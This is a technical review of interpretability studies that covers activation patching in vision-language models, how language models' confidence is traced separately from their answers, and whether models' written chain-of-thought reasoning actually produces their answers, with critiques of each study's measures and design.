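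| Positions patched | Answers that changed from the image's color to the usual color |
|---|---|
| All | 60–84% |
| Image only | 51–84% |
| Text only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

These percentages count only changes from the image's color to the usual one. With all positions patched, 96–100% of outputs changed in some way, so a flip rate that counted every change would have been much higher. Among pictures for which the model originally gave the image's color, the rate is 79–94%.

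Patching all positions at a layer is bound to have a large effect, because later layers compute only from the activations that reach them. The question is the same in both runs, so once every activation at a layer comes from the run on the yellow banana, the model should produce the same next token as it does for a yellow banana. This would be true at any layer, so the 60–84% is not evidence that the model selects its answer at the chosen layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that no patch moved an answer from the usual color to the image's color, and take this as evidence that the layer works in one direction. But the inserted activations came from a picture without the unusual color, so they could hardly have moved an answer to that color.

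Comparing image and text positions is more informative. At the chosen layer, the model's answer depends on activations at the image tokens and hardly at all on those at the text tokens. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that text positions contribute no causal information to the decision.

Salazar and colleagues show that this conclusion does not hold for other tasks. They took the object-naming experiment described earlier, in which the text activations in every layer came from a run on a different picture, and extended it to photographs and to questions about position.

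| Task | Answers that followed the patched text, simple drawings | Answers that followed the patched text, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Position of an object in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

Naming a color is closer to naming an object than to judging positions, so the low rate for text positions in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern. The studies also patched different layers. On questions about relative position, visual information moves from the image tokens to the text tokens in the model's middle layers. A text patch at a single earlier layer would therefore have little effect, even though the model later uses the text tokens.

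The result can change with the prompt and the image, even within one task. Patching the text tokens had no effect on object naming when the question was open-ended, but a substantial effect when the prompt listed the permitted answers. It also had a large effect when the image was pure noise.

Salazar and colleagues also computed a graded score for each layer, the normalized increase in the probability of the other picture's answer. They limited the score to between 0 and 1, so a patch that lowers this probability scores 0, the same as a patch that has no effect. Their layer maps therefore cannot show negative effects.

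### The last token and the choice of layer

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also conclude that patching the last token, the usual method in text-only models, fails in vision-language models. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They patched only the last token in five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, and in every model, patching at some layer changed at least half of the answers.

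Lietzow and colleagues varied the question instead of the picture. For a picture of a blue strawberry, for example, they asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" Then they patched activations from one run into the other. They kept only the pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of 467.

The different contrast does not fully explain the disagreement. In another experiment, Lietzow and colleagues varied the picture and kept the question fixed, and last-token patches still transferred the answer in the second half of the network. The depth of the patch is a more likely explanation. The last token can only carry information that attention has already brought to it, and in the final layer its activation completely determines the next token. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched at layer 12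 of 32 in one model, 19 of 32 in another and 18 of 28 in a third. At those depths, the color may not yet have reached the last token in a usable form. Their rate of 0–1% therefore applies to those layers and does not show that last-token patching fails in general.

The designs differ in several ways that affect their percentages:

| Study | What differs between the two runs | Where the patch goes | What the study counts or measures |
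|---|---|---|---|
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | The picture | One layer, at all positions or some of them | Changes from the image's color to the usual one |
| Salazar and colleagues | The picture | Image, text or last token, in one layer or all | Which picture's answer the model gives, and probability |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Mainly the question | The last token, in a layer, head or MLP | Any change in the top answer, and logit difference |

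### The same patches scored in two ways

Lietzow and colleagues report both the normalized logit difference and the flip rate, so their study comes closest to a test of the two measures on newer models. They used the logit difference to select 2.5–4.8% of attention heads as important. Most of these heads, which they call promoting heads, moved the logit difference toward the source run's answer in both patching directions. The flip rate depended far more on the direction. Patching a promoting head from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed 26.9–74.0% of answers, while patching in the other direction changed 0–2.6%.

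Lietzow and colleagues interpret the lopsided flips as a sign that models follow the image by default and need extra computation to answer from knowledge. Unequal margins could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the usual color leads by 2 logits when the question contains "usually", and the image's color leads by 8 when it contains "here". A patch that moves the logit difference by 3 in either direction restores 30% of the 10-logit gap both times, but it changes only the answer to the "usually" question.

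Many of the models' correct answers to the "usually" question may have had small margins when the picture was recolored. Accuracy on that question was 92–96% with the ordinary color but fell to 18–56% after recoloring. However, the restoration curves for whole layers, which use the normalized logit difference, also rise earlier and more strongly when the patch carries visual information. This supports some asymmetry, but the flip rates probably exaggerate it.

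The same caution applies to the ablation results, because an answer with a large lead can stay the same after components that contribute to it are removed. Setting all the promoting heads to zero changed 68–96% of answers to the "usually" question and 0.8–7.5% of answers to the "here" question.

Counting changed answers can also hide the contributions of single heads. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the group had 21 heads, and the stronger of the two single heads reported changed only 9.4% of answers when ablated alone. Lietzow and colleagues found that 85.5% of the answers that changed when they ablated the whole group did not change when they ablated any single head. Yet ablating single heads reduced the usual color's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. A search that counted changed answers would have missed most of these heads, which is consistent with Heimersheim and Nanda's warning about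 discrete measures.

The logit difference is less reliable when neither candidate is the model's next token. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared the logits of the two colors at the final layer and found that the image's color had the higher logit on 58% of 493 pictures in the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 model. But when they measured accuracy on 293 of those pictures for a later experiment, the model answered with the image's color 83.6% of the time. In InternVL2 and one other model, the image's color ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary. These models probably begin their answers with some other word, so the researchers compared the logits before the models reached the color.

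The choice of measure affects the study's main argument. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the strength of the visual signal inside a model does not predict whether the model follows the image, but the gap between the two logits does (correlation 0.847 across seven models). However, in that analysis they count an item as a success when the image's color has the higher final logit. The average gap and the share of items with a positive gap are likely to rise together, so the correlation is weak evidence about the answers the models write.

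The logits were also a poor guide to where an intervention would improve those answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues located the layer at which the logit for the image's color first exceeds the logit for the usual color, and tried to make InternVL2 follow the image more often by adding a vector to its activations. Accuracy rose by at most 0.3 percentage points when they intervened at that layer. It rose by up to 3.8 points at layer 3, where 14 wrong answers became correct and 3 correct answers became wrong. They chose the best of several layers and vector strengths, so the gain may be somewhat inflated.

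### Which answer the logit difference should favor

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used the logit difference to study a different failure. They asked five models whether an object appeared in a picture, and looked at cases where it did not. The models hallucinated, wrongly answering "yes", on 12.6–15.9% of the items. Liu and colleagues added noise to all the image vectors, restored one attention or MLP block at a time from the clean run, and measured the logit of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one.

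Liu and colleagues call one group of components the grounding pathway because its effects were larger when the model answered correctly. On correct items, restoring one of these components raised the logit difference by an average of 0.13 to 1.59, depending on the model. On hallucinated items, restoring one lowered it by an average of 0.07 to 1.08. They describe this as a reversal, in which components that normally support the truth come to support the hallucination.

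The reversal depends on the choice of reference answer. On a hallucinated item, the clean answer is "yes" and the gold answer is "no". Measuring the logit of the clean answer minus that of the other answer would flip the sign on those items but not on the correct ones. The grounding components would then have a positive average effect in both groups, which suggests more simply that they carry whatever the model took from the image, right or wrong. The sign change is not automatic, since a second group of components, which Liu and colleagues call the hallucination pathway, did not reverse consistently.

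Liu and colleagues also restored whole pathways at once. The size of the joint effect on the logit difference was only 7–69% of the total size of the single effects, with an average of 32%. If the effects were additive, the joint effect would equal their sum. When Zhang and Nanda patched several MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together, the joint effect instead exceeded the sum of the single-layer effects. At its peak, the joint effect on probability was 1.4 to 1.75 times that sum, and with most combinations of measure and corruption it was at least 20% larger. Using the logit difference removes softmax's distortion, but components also affect one another, so patching them one at a time cannot show how much a group contributes.

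To test their map, Liu and colleagues scaled down the outputs of the hallucination pathway and counted answers, which follows the advice to search with a graded measure and confirm with a discrete one. They chose the strength of the scaling on 100 items and tested it on 400 others. Hallucinations fell by up to 76%, and accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points. Fewer false "yes" answers should raise accuracy, so wherever accuracy fell, the intervention must also have made some correct answers wrong.

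## Tracing a model's confidence separately from its answer

The measures described so far record how probable an answer is, how far it scores above a rival, or whether it matches the gold answer. Researchers can run the same interventions and record the model's confidence instead, to find out which parts of the network produce it and whether those parts also produce the answer. The results depend on how they define confidence, because papers use the word for at least four signals.

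### Four signals called confidence

| Signal | What the experimenter needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the generated answer | Token probabilities | Other wordings of the same answer |
| Length-normalized log-probability | Token probabilities | Other wordings, and single doubtful tokens in a long answer |
| A number the model states | Only the model's text | Differences between answers that all receive the same high number |
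| A probe trained to predict correctness | Activations, and graded answers for training | Whether the model itself uses the information |

*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that token probabilities mix uncertainty about content with uncertainty about form, as when "NYC" and "New York City" split the probability of one answer. Token probabilities are therefore a poor proxy for confidence on open-ended questions. Length-normalized log-probability, the mean per token, removes the penalty for long answers but not the effect of wording.

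Asking a model to rate its confidence requires no access to its internals. But the rating is itself a generated answer with its own probability, so a model can be 95% likely to write "5 out of 5" about a wrong answer. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, may pick up information that the model never uses, and it often works less well on kinds of questions absent from its training data.

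None of these signals comes close to measuring correctness directly. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, compared confidence scores on three recent reasoning models and four benchmarks. Mean log-probability had a ranking score of 0.67. The probability of "True" when the model was asked whether its answer was true scored 0.57. The number of generated tokens scored 0.69, because wrong answers tend to be longer. When Braun and colleagues compared only outputs of similar length, the score for token count fell to 0.52 and the score for mean log-probability fell to 0.65.

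The same intervention can also have very different effects on different expressions of confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one about a pencil hidden in one of three boxes. If the story rules out only one box, the model should express uncertainty. It was wrongly certain in 14% of such stories when the prompt called for expressing uncertainty by writing "might", 27% when it called for answering "I don't know", and 80% when it called for a score below 5 on a five-point scale.

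Mazzaccara and colleagues then tripled the activity of 20 internal features that push the model toward words like "might". This corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 scores. The expected score fell steadily but only slightly as the boost increased. Because the model had given "5" an average probability of 0.95 on these items, this drop almost never changed the score it wrote.

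### The same restorations scored by probability and by a probe

Teplica and colleagues asked whether the parts of a model that produce its answers also produce its uncertainty. They studied eight models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, all now superseded. They trained a probe to predict the share of a model's answers to a question that will be correct, using the last layer's activation at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. For training data, they sampled and graded 32 answers to each of several thousand questions.

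For causal tracing, they drew 100 questions from a set of facts. They corrupted each question by setting the initial vectors of the subject's name to zero, then restored clean activations at one location at a time. After each restoration they recorded m, the probability of the correct answer's first token, and p, the output of the probe. If the same parts of the model produce both, a restoration should recover the same share of each:

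(m restored − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted) = (p restored − p corrupted) / (p clean − p corrupted).

Suppose m falls from 0.80 in the clean run to 0.10 in the corrupted run, and p falls from 0.90 to 0.30. A restoration that raises p to 0.60 recovers half of the probe's drop, so the equation predicts that m will be 0.45.

Teplica and colleagues measured the fit of these predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average of m. It can be negative here because they did not fit the line to the data. R² was above 0.6 in most cases. They also shuffled the locations at random to see how well the predictions would fit by chance. The real fit was significantly better in 403 of 414 tests, each covering one question and one model.

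Restoring a vector sometimes moved the answer's probability and the probe's confidence in opposite directions. For a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the vector for "Google" lowered the probability of the answer "Google" below its value in the corrupted run but raised the probe's confidence. This was common when the correct answer appeared in the question. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the models may have components that suppress copying from the prompt, like the negative name movers in GPT-2. An experimenter who recorded only the probe's output would conclude that restoring "Google" helped the model answer.

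They also excluded questions on which the correct token had a clean probability of 0.05 or less, because there was almost nothing to restore. The tests therefore cover only 48 to 55 questions per model. One excluded question was about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays. The model got it wrong, but the probe's confidence was high. Teplica and colleagues suspect that in such cases the probe may follow the path of the model's wrong answer. They could have tested this by tracking the probability of the clean answer instead of the correct one. Without such a test, the results leave out the questions on which confidence and correctness differ most.

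### How far this supports shared circuits

Teplica and colleagues conclude that the same parts of the model handle answers and uncertainty, but some of the agreement between the two scores follows from the design. The probe reads the vector from which the model also computes the first token of its answer, so restoring that vector restores both scores completely. Restoring a token that comes before the subject changes neither score, because the corruption never reached it. The scores therefore agree at these locations whatever the model does in between. Shuffling also disrupts this built-in agreement, so finding more agreement than in the shuffled data is only weak evidence for the conclusion.

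The fit was weaker when Teplica and colleagues removed one attention or MLP layer at a time by setting its output to zero. They predicted that the drop in accuracy would equal the absolute change in the probe's average output. Across 38 combinations of model and dataset, the median R² was 0.33, with values ranging from −0.81 to 0.93. The prediction still beat chance in 36 of them. They used the absolute change because severe damage to a model can raise the probe's output without improving the model's answers. With this measure, however, a layer counts as shared even if removing it lowers accuracy and raises confidence.

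The ablation fit can also be good when the probe is poor. For Llama 2 13B on one set of school science questions, the probe separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (balanced accuracy 0.501), but the ablation fit was 0.84, one of the best in the study. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing certain layers can badly damage a model's ability to write coherent text. Both scores may change most when such a layer is zeroed, even if the probe provides little information about which answers are right.

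They also ablated random sets of layers and used regression to estimate how much each layer contributed to accuracy and to the probe's output. The two sets of estimates were correlated, but one explained only 6–53% of the variance in the other.

*SCIURus* gives good evidence that answers and the probe's confidence depend on many of the same layers and token positions, but weaker evidence that they depend on the same computation. A layer contains many heads and thousands of neurons, and some of them could contribute to the answer while others contribute to the confidence signal. Teplica and colleagues also found that the two kinds of information often reach the last token through attention in different layers.

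### Restoring stated confidence and error detection

Two studies from 2026 patched the newer Gemma 3 27B while it judged its own answers to trivia questions. In both, the prompt contained a question and the model's earlier answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* asked the model to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Kumaran and colleagues' study of error detection asked the model whether the answer was correct, yes or no.

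Both studies corrupted the prompt by replacing the initial vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other prompts, so the model could still process the question but not the specific answer. The studies then restored the clean activation at one position and one layer.

In the confidence study, the corruption lowered the stated confidence to the lowest class. The researchers used only items with high initial confidence, so it had room to fall. Kumaran and colleagues measured error detection with d′, a statistic from psychology that compares how often the model outputs "yes" for right and for wrong answers and is zero if the two rates are equal. On 1,000 questions, the corruption reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09.

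| Position restored | Recovery of stated confidence | Recovery of error detection |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | Not reported | About 100%, layer 15 |
| Line break after the answer | Partial, peaking at layer 25 | About 74%, layer 30 |
| Token after the line break | None | None |
| Last token of the prompt | Nearly complete, after layer 30 | About 107%, layer 35 |

Recovery at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, because the model computes its response from that position. Recovery at the line break is more interesting because the line break comes before the request for a judgment, so the model must already be gathering information about the answer there. In the confidence study, blocking attention from the line break to the answer tokens disrupted the stated confidence, which supports this explanation.

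However, error detection does not depend on the line break alone, since replacing its activation with an average had no effect at any layer. Doing the same to the last token of the answer removed error detection almost entirely at some layers. At layer 27, ablating that token alone left d′ at 0.82, and ablating both positions left it at 0.31. The two positions therefore seem to carry some of the same information. When positions overlap in this way, denoising can show that one of them matters even though noising it has no effect.

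Kumaran and colleagues could also predict the model's verdict from activations at later tokens where restoration had no effect. A probe can find information at a position even if the model doesn't use it from there, so only an intervention can show whether it does.

### Whether stated confidence carries more than log-probability

Stated confidence seems to reflect more than token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities, including the length-normalized mean, the minimum and the first token's value, together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Some of the remaining variance is probably noise, since the model's stated confidence in one run explained only about 40% of the variance in its stated confidence on the same questions in another run.

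The study also included interventions at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the first answer token. Steering, patching and ablating this position changed the stated confidence no more than doing the same at a control token. The model's stated confidence therefore does not come directly from the activation that produced the first answer token.

Kumaran and colleagues found a similar gap in error detection. Log-probability had a ranking score of 0.67 for predicting whether the model would endorse its answer, and adding stated confidence raised the score to 0.83. Among wrong answers only, log-probability scored 0.48, about chance, while stated confidence scored 0.74.

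Stated confidence thus has information about the model's later judgment that these log-probabilities lack, but in the same study it was slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers, with a score of 0.74 against 0.76 for log-probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in four models that were allowed to abstain from multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence predicted abstention independently of log-probability in every model, although it was worse at separating right from wrong answers.

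Kumaran and colleagues argue that their error-detection results rule out the idea that the model judges an answer using only the signal that generated it. The results do rule out a simple readout of the log-probabilities they tested, but Teplica and colleagues point out that those log-probabilities depend on the answer's wording. Adding up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning might explain more of the stated confidence, so part of the gap between log-probability and stated confidence could come from how answer probability was measured.

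### Whether the findings conflict

*SCIURus* found that confidence and answers depend largely on the same parts of a model, while the Gemma study found that stated confidence does not depend on the position that generates the answer. These findings are compatible because the probe in *SCIURus* estimates confidence from the question, before the model has chosen an answer, whereas Gemma's stated confidence applies to a specific answer already in the prompt.

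Kumaran and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal in Gemma. They trained one probe to forecast whether the model knows the answer to a question and another to predict whether it will endorse the answer it gave. The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. The line break still helped predict whether an answer would change after they added the forecast to the model's other outputs. Perpendicular weights alone are weak evidence that the signals are independent, because the probes' outputs can still be correlated if the activations vary together along both directions.

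A more serious disagreement is over how closely stated confidence reflects the quality of an answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which output their confidence as a number from 0 to 99. When a model's answer was wrong, they replaced it in the prompt with the correct one and changed nothing else. They then measured the average logit of six high numbers minus that of six low numbers, and searched for components that affected this difference.

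Zhao and colleagues found a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that raised the stated confidence. The group was largely the same across different sets of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important connections reduced the preference for high numbers by 74–79%. The researchers conclude that these components respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is correct, and contrast this with the shared parts found in *SCIURus*.

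The location of these components agrees with the Gemma results, in which late layers at the end of the prompt also determined what Gemma stated. The Gemma study removed all information about the specific answer, so it could find any part of the model that used the answer to judge confidence. Zhao and colleagues instead replaced a wrong answer with a right one, so their patches could detect only what differed between the two. They also searched for components using only cases in which the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. The model favored the wrong answer in those cases, so the components they found may be less typical of cases where it judges correctly.

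The models may also differ in how well they judge answers. Gemma's stated confidence had a ranking score of about 0.7, so it was somewhat sensitive to correctness, but models a ninth of its size may do worse. Applying both corruptions to the same model would be the clearest way to settle this, but nobody has done it yet.

Zhao and colleagues also used their components to make the models less overconfident. In Llama, replacing the components' activations with averages reduced the calibration error on one dataset from 0.570 to 0.018. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. A model that assigned every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy would have zero calibration error, but its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A low calibration error therefore does not show that the remaining confidence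 signal is more informative than before.

### Separating confidence from content

A component that changes a model's confidence need not carry information about what the answer is. In *SCIURus*, restoring "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the correct answer less likely. Entropy neurons can also change confidence without changing the most probable token.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tested this distinction by swapping activations between unrelated questions. The researchers took the activation at the line break from a question on which Gemma had stated low confidence and inserted it into a high-confidence run. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps in the other direction raised it. Control swaps between questions with similar confidence had a smaller effect. The inserted activation therefore carried information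 about confidence in a different answer.

Such experiments cannot show where the answer came from, because it is already fixed in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues also let the model answer again. It changed 97% of the wrong answers that it had marked as wrong, but only about a third of its changed answers were correct. Doubting an answer was enough to make the model abandon it, but usually not enough for the model to find the right one. A probe at the line break predicted which changes would succeed only weakly, with a ranking score of 0.61, but the stated confidence and other outputs predicted this no better than chance.

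A definition of confidence can also mix it with a preference for a particular response. In the study of abstention, Kumaran, Daw and their coauthors steered Gemma by adding a vector that represented the difference between confident and unconfident items. Steering toward higher confidence made the model abstain less, and steering toward lower confidence made it abstain more. They balanced the answer options across the two groups, so the vector should not have favored any one of them. But they defined confidence by how much more probable the best answer was than the option to abstain. The vector may therefore have worked partly by changing the model's preference for abstaining rather than its confidence in its answer.

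To separate confidence from content, an experimenter can choose source runs that differ from the target run in only one of them. Suppose the target run answers "Paris" with high confidence:

| Source of the patched activation | Effect if the component carries content | Effect if the component carries confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A run that answers "Rome" with high confidence | "Rome" becomes more likely | Little change |
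| A run that answers "Paris" with low confidence | Little change | "Paris" becomes less likely, with no particular replacement |

Patching a component from a run that answers "Rome" into a run that answers "Paris" can lower the probability of "Paris" whether the component carries information about the answer or affects only confidence. The experimenter therefore also has to record where the lost probability goes. If most of it goes to "Rome", the component probably carries information about the answer. If it spreads over many other tokens, the component may affect only confidence, or the patch may have damaged the model. Patching from another run that answers "Paris" with high confidence helps to rule out damage, because this should change very little if patching itself does no harm.

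## Testing whether written reasoning produced the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can also produce an answer internally first and then write steps that lead to it, even though the text often reads like a record of how the model got there. If the answer depends on the steps, changing them should change the answer.

Researchers test whether written reasoning produced the answer in two main ways. One is to alter the text, for example by replacing a number, and let the model continue. The other is to leave the text unchanged and patch the activations (often called hidden states) at its tokens. Patching also works for latent reasoning tokens, which have no text to alter. Studies of both kinds usually score the generated answer, either for accuracy or for whether it matches what the altered text or the patch implies.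 These scores miss any effect that shifts probability without changing the top answer.

### Changing one number in a written sum

In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) altered numbers in the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The model had to add two three-digit numbers, which it may be able to do without writing out any steps. To make the runs comparable, the researchers built 256 chains of thought from a template based on the model's own output. For 212 + 345, the main part would read "212 + 300 = 512, 512 + 40 = 552, 552 + 5 = 557".

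Suppose the experimenter changes the second 512 to 612, so that the text ends with "512, 612 + 40 =". If the model continues with 652, the counterfactual answer, it has used the altered number. If it continues with 552, the original answer, it has found the sum without using that number. The original answer is also the correct one, so the share of original answers is both a preservation rate and an accuracy.

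Across five steps of the chain, the model gave the counterfactual answer 39.3% of the time on average. At the step "So the sum is", where it only had to copy the total it had just read, it gave each answer about half the time. Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of these cases the model had determined the answer independently of the chain. That conclusion is too strong, because the chain still contained "552 + 5", which the model could have used to compute the right total.

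Further edits show how much such leftovers matter. In the example above, the number 512 appears twice, first as a result and then as an input to the next sum. Kang and colleagues changed each copy separately and then both together:

| Number changed | Counterfactual answers at the next sum |
|---|---|
| First copy only | 9.4% |
| Second copy only | 21.1% |
| Both copies | 100% |

The same thing happened with the answer given to the user. The chain ends by stating the total twice. Changing only the last statement never changed the answer, but changing both produced the counterfactual answer 99.2% of the time. An experimenter who made only the single edit would have concluded that the answer did not depend on the chain. Noising one of two attention heads that can each produce the answer alone causes the same problem.

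Kang and colleagues also examined the probabilities behind these counts. On average, an answer's probability was roughly proportional to how often it came first. Within single runs, however, the original and counterfactual answers often both had substantial probability. They infer that separate mechanisms were computing the two answers. Uncertainty within a single mechanism about which number to use could produce the same split, so the probabilities alone can't show which explanation is correct. The study did not separately measure confidence in the generated answer.

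In another experiment, the model continued its reasoning freely after the altered number. Two of the researchers labeled 60 continuations by hand, and a language model labeled all 3,072:

| What the model did next | Labeled by hand | Labeled by a model | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% | Correct |
| Carried the error through to the end | 3.3% | 11.7% | Wrong |
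| Added an unnecessary step that brought the sum back on track | 10.0% | 15.7% | Correct |
| Reached the wrong total, then gave the right one anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% | Correct |

Accuracy was about 97% by the hand labels and 88% by the model's labels. A common measure of faithfulness from 2023 treats an unchanged final answer as a sign that the reasoning did not matter. Kang and colleagues object that most of these answers stayed the same because the model had found and fixed the error, which it could do only by using the text. The probability of the correct answer at the end would not help much either, because it should be high again after a correction. Measuring that probability right after the altered number and at each later step would show whether the error had ever lowered it.

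### Whether the test changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues propose, based on these results, that the model uses the written numbers in an ordinary run but relies on other sources when an experimenter alters one. The test would then change the mechanism it is supposed to measure.

Their best evidence comes from attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. They recorded these patterns on 20 other addition problems and imposed them on runs with an altered number. At the step from the example above, the model gave the counterfactual answer 21.1% of the time when its attention was free to adjust. The rate rose to 73.3% with patterns from unaltered runs. It was 14.7% with patterns from other altered runs, so imposing a pattern does not by itself raise the rate. The model therefore seems to shift its attention away from the altered number, but the effect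 varies between steps. At "So the sum is", both kinds of imposed pattern lowered the rate, perhaps because imposing attention damages the computation.

They also patched in the number's activation from a run on a problem where that number was correct, one layer at a time. The counterfactual answer was most common when they patched layers 5 to 19. Patches in earlier or later layers mostly left the original answer unchanged. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that the early layers detect the conflict and that a patch in the middle layers comes too late for the model to adapt. But by the middle layers, the activation also holds other information about the problem it came from, which could favor the counterfactual answer for a different reason. The failure of late patches is less informative, because by those layers the information later tokens use has already been passed to them.

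A third experiment was inconclusive. Subtracting a vector associated with doubt and backtracking raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, but the altered runs did not contain noticeably more of this vector than the unaltered ones.

Kang and colleagues conclude that it may be very hard in general to confirm by experiment how a model works in normal use, but their data support a narrower claim. Changing both copies of a number brought the rate to 100% without any control of attention, even though the text then contained a false sum, "212 + 300 = 612". The conflict between the two copies therefore seems to matter more than the presence of an error, and an experimenter can avoid that conflict by editing both copies consistently. Neither method reproduces normal use, because the model would rarely write such an error itself, and imposed attention combines one problem's patterns with another problem's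 numbers. But the evidence for a change of mechanism comes mainly from one step of one easy task. With most other prompts, and with a smaller DeepSeek model, nearly every step gave almost all counterfactual or almost all original answers.

### Where the text states the answer

Some researchers rank the steps of a reasoning chain by importance by corrupting one step at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that this ranking mostly reflects where the text states the final answer.

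Worked solutions in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, typically end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B these solutions with one third corrupted, by swapping operations and adding one to numbers, and then repeated the test without the answer line:

| Part corrupted | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
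| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

When the answer line is present, corrupting the last third of the reasoning causes a drop of 76 percentage points, so the final steps appear to produce the answer. Without the answer line, the same corruption causes a drop of only 4 points, about 19 times smaller, and the middle third becomes the most sensitive. Garcia describes this as a matched comparison on 300 problems, but the results table lists 100 problems for the original format. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, although the difference is far too large for sample size to explain.

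Adding one to every number turns "The answer is 24" into "The answer is 25". A model that copies this line gets the problem wrong, but so does a model that can no longer follow the reasoning, and accuracy is the same for both. To separate them, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line independently and counted how often the model repeated the wrong stated answer:

| Reasoning | Stated answer | Accuracy | Repeated the wrong answer |
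|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | – |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | – |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 56% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 95% |

The answer line has a larger effect than the reasoning, but Garcia overstates the difference in concluding that the line matters far more. The reasoning matters a good deal when the line is wrong, since correct steps then raise accuracy from 2% to 40%. When the line is right, copying it is enough for nearly perfect accuracy, so the reasoning can add almost nothing. Corrupt steps might still lower the probability of the correct answer, which would reveal an influence that a change in accuracy from 100% to 95% mostly hides.

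Low accuracy does not prove copying either. When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was given correct reasoning with a wrong final line, its accuracy was 0%, but it repeated the wrong answer only 47% of the time. The rest of the time, it gave an answer that was neither the correct one nor the one in the final line. Its accuracy was only 33% even when the final line was correct, so many of its errors must have had other causes.

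Copying was much rarer in larger models. In the same test, three models of about 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer 98–100% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. The wording and position of the line also mattered. With a different version of the line, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer 59% of the time, and this fell to 2% when Garcia moved it to a header before the question.

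Garcia recommends that every study of this kind include a question-only control, in which the model gets the problem without a reasoning chain. If the model does just as well without the chain, we can't tell whether it uses the chain from the fact that its accuracy survives corruption. Qwen 2.5-3B solved 6% of the GSM8K problems from the question alone and 97% with the chain. On a set of harder synthetic problems, it scored 8.3% from the question alone and 18.3% with the chain. With only 60 problems, that difference is not significant, so corruption results from that set are hard to interpret for this model.

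The control has two limits. A model that can answer without a chain may still use one when it is present, just as GPT-OSS-20B could use either of two copies of a number. A large gap might also come entirely from the answer line. Garcia's test without that line addresses the second limit, since Qwen 2.5-3B still scored 96%, though it scored only 58% in another version of the test.

All these experiments use finished chains. To see when an answer forms, Garcia also interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B while it was writing its own reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy was 1.5% before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% at the end. Garcia takes this as evidence that the model does not settle on its answer early. But accuracy can show when an answer formed only on the problems the model eventually solved. On the other 44%, the model might have settled on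 a wrong answer from the start, and accuracy would still have been zero throughout. Treating the model's final answer as the clean answer and recording its probability at every interruption would cover both groups. It would also show an answer's probability rising before that answer became the most probable.

### Patching hidden states from the reasoning

Text corruption tests what the model reads, but the activations at a token may hold more information than its text. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* tests this by running each GSM8K problem twice, once with written reasoning and once with a prompt that asks for only the answer. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. The researchers took the activation at one token of the written reasoning, inserted it in the same layer at the last token of the direct-answer prompt,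 and let the model write up to 400 tokens. They did this for every token of the reasoning and about half of the layers.

At least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5% of problems, including all but six of those the model had answered wrongly with its own reasoning. This measure is lenient, because each problem allowed a very large number of patches and only one had to succeed. Individual patches succeeded 18% to 33% of the time, depending on the layer.

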